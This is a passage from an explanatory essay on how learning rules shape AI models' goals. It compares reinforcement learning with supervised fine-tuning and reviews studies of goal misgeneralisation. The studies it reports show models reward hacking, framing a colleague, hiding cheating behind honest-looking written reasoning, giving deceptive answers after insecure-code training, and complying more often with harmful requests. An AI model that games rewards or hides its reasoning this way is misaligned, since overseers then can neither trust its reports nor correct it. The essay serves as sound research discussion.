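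Jose and Stastny also tried to give permission in advance. They trained a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a way to help developers find flaws. The model then described hacking favourably, even when challenged. But after it learned to hack, it was more misaligned than the models without such training, with scores between 0.37 and 0.55. Other documents linked hacking to consequentialism, the view that results determine whether an act is right. The model had not strongly associated the two before, and this training worked as intended: learning to hack made the model give more consequentialist reasons. Earlier training can therefore change how the same reward generalises, but a model's stated opinions may be a poor guide to that change.

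The effect does not appear reliably in every model. Golechha, Black and Bloom trained four open models at the UK AI Security Institute for *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The models usually learned to cheat, but their wider misalignment was low and uneven. When the prompt described the hacks, the most misaligned models misbehaved in only 4.0% to 6.4% of tests on average. Chance also had a large effect. In another set of experiments, two runs of the same 7-billion-parameter model that differed only in random seed framed a colleague in 65% and 39% of tests. Giving the models permission to cheat had no measurable benefit, though Golechha and colleagues say that low rates and wide margins of error make this hard to interpret.

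They also found some evidence that the training objective matters. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. With this penalty, a 32-billion-parameter model learned to cheat while its written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. Without it, the model wrote openly about the cheating and was more misaligned. But the 7-billion-parameter model's overall rate of misalignment was almost the same with the largest penalty (4.3%) as with none (4.0%). The penalty has no counterpart in the formula for the reward prediction error, so we can learn little about dopamine's role from this result.

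### Misalignment without a reward signal

In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a model to reproduce example answers. Like pretraining, the method involves no reward prediction error, but it can still cause emergent misalignment. Jose and Stastny describe an experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user that it was insecure. The models then gave harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions.

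*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the same effect from reinforcement learning that rewarded incorrect answers. A reward is a single number, so it carries much less information than a written example. The paper therefore suggests that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has an internal representation of it. Since two very different learning rules can produce similar changes in behaviour, the reward prediction error is unlikely to be their main cause.

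The method still made some difference. Under reinforcement learning, but not supervised fine-tuning, models trained only to be helpful became more misaligned than models with safety training. The paper's hypothesis is that the starting model matters more when a model learns from its own answers. Suppose, for example, that a model makes an innocent mistake in one answer out of ten and a malicious one in one out of 10,000. Rewarding wrong answers would mostly strengthen innocent mistakes, because the model would rarely produce malicious ones, whereas supervised fine-tuning could train it on a malicious answer every time.

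This may help explain why some open models showed almost no wider misalignment after they learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, although supervised fine-tuning can make the same models broadly misaligned. The training tasks also differed, so the training method may not be the cause.

### Reinforcement learning compared with imitation

The best-known evidence that the training method matters comes from Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, where SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning. In one task, a model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In another task, the model learned to navigate streets with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". The prompt always stated the current rule. Under the new rules, the models scored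 as follows:

| Task | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in words | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards shown as pictures | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation described in words | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation with pictures | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found a similar difference in forgetting. When models reached the same level on a new task, those trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities. Forgetting depended on how far a model's answers to the new task had moved from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence.

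One experiment on this used a small network that saw a handwritten digit and could correctly answer an even digit with any even digit, or an odd digit with any odd one. Suppose that, for an even digit, the network initially gives "2" a probability of 0.3 and "4" a probability of 0.1, with the rest on wrong answers. Reinforcement learning tends to scale up the correct answers in proportion, to 0.75 and 0.25. The distance moved, measured by one form of KL divergence, is ln(1/0.4), or 0.92. If the supervised examples always give "4" as the answer, the network moves to a probability of 1 for "4", a distance of ln(1/0.1), or 2.30. Both networks now answer correctly, but the supervised one has changed more than it needed to.

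Shenfeld and colleagues then compared four training methods on science questions to find out which feature of reinforcement learning reduces forgetting. Models trained on their own answers forgot less, whether or not the method also used wrong answers as negative examples. One of these methods gives each correct answer a weight of 1 and each wrong answer 0. It subtracts no baseline, so it has no reward prediction error, but it behaved much like GRPO. Of these comparisons, this one comes closest to testing the error term itself, and the term seems to have made little difference to forgetting.

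Supervised learning can cause less forgetting than reinforcement learning if it uses the right examples. Shenfeld and colleagues found this on the digit task when they chose labels as close as possible to the network's original outputs.

Later work has also found that supervised learning generalises better than the 2025 results suggested. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 worked maths solutions. After one pass through them, it had improved at maths but gained little elsewhere. After eight passes, its score on graduate-level science questions had risen from 44.1% to 63.3%, and its programming score from 37.5% to 55.1%. The same training on lower-quality solutions reduced the science score to 38.4% and the programming score to 20.4%.

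Earlier comparisons may also have favoured reinforcement learning by giving it more data. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that a reinforcement learner in their set-up makes eight attempts at each question, while a supervised learner usually gets one correct answer. To match this, they trained the supervised learner on about 138,000 attempts, some 98,000 of which had reached the wrong answer. It then generalised about as well as the reinforcement learner. It did better when a tenth of the attempts came from a larger model, but the other nine-tenths came from a model already trained by reinforcement learning. A model can therefore acquire these abilities without receiving any reward itself, but trial and error may still have been needed to find the answers it copied.

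Most of these measurements concern abilities, which are a poor guide to motives. Ren and colleagues found that the maths training also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. The models' written reasoning included justifications for helping, such as that the request was "for educational purposes". Safety fell much less when the researchers removed the long reasoning from the training examples and kept only the short solutions. The same learning rule therefore improved reasoning outside maths but reduced safety, and the form of the examples strongly affected the size of that reduction.

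### Means that become ends

An agent can also learn to pursue something that was only useful for getting reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect keys and open chests, but rewarded it only for opening chests. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Keys had been scarce in training, so collecting as many as possible had worked well.

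In this case the reward function was correct, but the learner turned a means into an end. A reward function can also treat a means as an end from the start. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that wrongly assumes she enjoys them will keep serving vegetables when it could have looked for a healthier ice cream.

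Marklund and colleagues describe the confusion as a mixture of reward and value, where value again means expected future reward:

mistaken reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

Here β (beta) is the degree of confusion, from just above 0 to 1. Their example has three states: a starting state, a means that costs 1, and an end that brings a large reward and returns the agent to the start. Suppose the end is worth 100 and each attempt to leave the start succeeds one time in 100. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. If β is only 0.05, the figures are:

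| State | True reward | Value compared with the start | Mistaken reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Means | −1 | 97.1 | 3.9 |
| End | 100 | 99.0 | 99.95 |

Under the mistaken reward, going round earns about 1.02 per step and staying at the means earns 3.9, so the best policy is to stay there for ever. Under the true reward, that policy earns −1 per step, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that even slightly confusing the means with the end has this effect if the end is valuable enough and takes long enough to reach again.

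They also show how a program can confuse value with reward when it learns a reward function from people's choices, as in RLHF. People choose partly by what they expect to happen later, but the usual method assumes they judge only what they have been shown. In one version of the model, where people compare single steps, the program treats value as reward, which corresponds to a β of 1.

The theorem applies to any learner that finds the best policy for the reward function it is given. Replacing TD errors with another method would not solve the problem unless the new method were too weak to find that policy.

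Biological reward functions probably contain a similar mixture. Innate rewards such as food and company are means to reproduction that evolution turned into ends. People don't usually see this as a fault, because they care about food and friends and not about having as many descendants as possible. But a designer who wants an agent to pursue a particular end has reason to worry about it.

In Byrnes's theory, the outputs of learned predictors become part of the reward, which is another possible source of confusion. The mechanism he thinks preserves concern for an absent friend might also make someone keep wanting something that had only ever been useful. Marklund and colleagues' theorems don't cover this case, but they show why copying the brain's reward function could also copy mistakes about what matters.

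### How long a learned restraint lasts

The learning rule could also affect how well an agent's values survive later training. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models an agent that sometimes has to choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. The agent learns how to balance the two by counting how often each choice has been rewarded. If later training rewards only the task, the agent gradually abandons the rule. This takes longer the more often it was previously rewarded for following the rule, but happens sooner if its memory is limited.

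Suppose an agent has been rewarded 90 times for good conduct and 10 times for completing the task, and so chooses good conduct 90% of the time. If it counts all its experience equally, it needs another 80 rewards for the task before that figure falls to 50%. Suppose a second agent also starts at 90% but updates the figure by the Rescorla-Wagner rule with a learning rate of 0.1. Its figure drops below 50% after only six rewards for the task.

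The two agents receive the same later rewards in the same order, so the difference comes from how they learn. But both use prediction errors, because counting everything equally is the same as using the Rescorla-Wagner rule with a learning rate that shrinks as experience accumulates. How quickly old experience loses influence makes the difference in this example, and engineers could adjust that without copying the brain. Brennan and colleagues' experiments with small neural networks also suggest that memory matters, but the researchers don't claim that the same mechanisms govern today's language models.

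### The missing experiment

None of these studies changed only how an agent learns value and then measured what it pursued. Langosco and colleagues measured goals, but their video-game agents all used the same algorithm. Shenfeld and colleagues removed the baseline but measured forgetting rather than goals. Comparisons of reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning usually changed both the update rule and the source of the training examples.

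Researchers could run the missing experiment in CoinRun. They would train several groups of agents with the same network, starting weights, levels and rewards, and vary only the number that scales each update. One group would use TD errors from a critic. Another would subtract the average result of several attempts at the same level, as GRPO does, and another would use the raw reward with nothing subtracted. The researchers would compare agents that were equally good at the training levels, because a more skilful agent might reach more coins whatever it was pursuing. They would then move the coin and calculate

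coin-seeking = (success rate − accidental rate) / (1 − accidental rate)

where the accidental rate is how often an agent that ignored the coin would touch it anyway. An agent that succeeded in 59% of levels, with an accidental rate of 55%, would score 0.04/0.45, or about 0.09. One that always got the coin would score 1.

The experiment should also vary how many training levels have a moved coin. If the learning rule matters only when training leaves the goal open, the groups should differ most when the coin is always at the end of the level, and become more alike as it is moved in more levels. If the difference persisted, that would suggest a stronger effect. If the groups never differed by more than repeated runs of the same method do, the error term probably has little influence on goals, at least in this game.

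Agents that learn by trial and error also create their own experience, which complicates the comparison. One learning rule might lead an agent to wander more and so touch the coin from more directions. The researchers could check for this by repeating the experiment with every group learning from the same recorded games. If the groups no longer differed, the learning rule had probably affected the agents' goals by changing what they experienced.

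A similar experiment with language models could use Jose and Stastny's programming tasks. Researchers would train models with a critic, with group averages and with no baseline, and test each method with and without giving the models permission to cheat. They would need many runs of each combination, since Golechha and colleagues got very different results from two runs of the same training. If permission changed the models' later behaviour far more than the choice of method did, developers would learn more about their models' motives by studying prompts and prior training than by making the error signal more like dopamine.

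Neither experiment would test Byrnes's claim that people care about others because of social rewards. To test it, researchers would have to keep the learning rule fixed and change the reward function, for example by rewarding some agents when others do well. They could then put all the agents in new situations where helping brought no reward and see which still helped.
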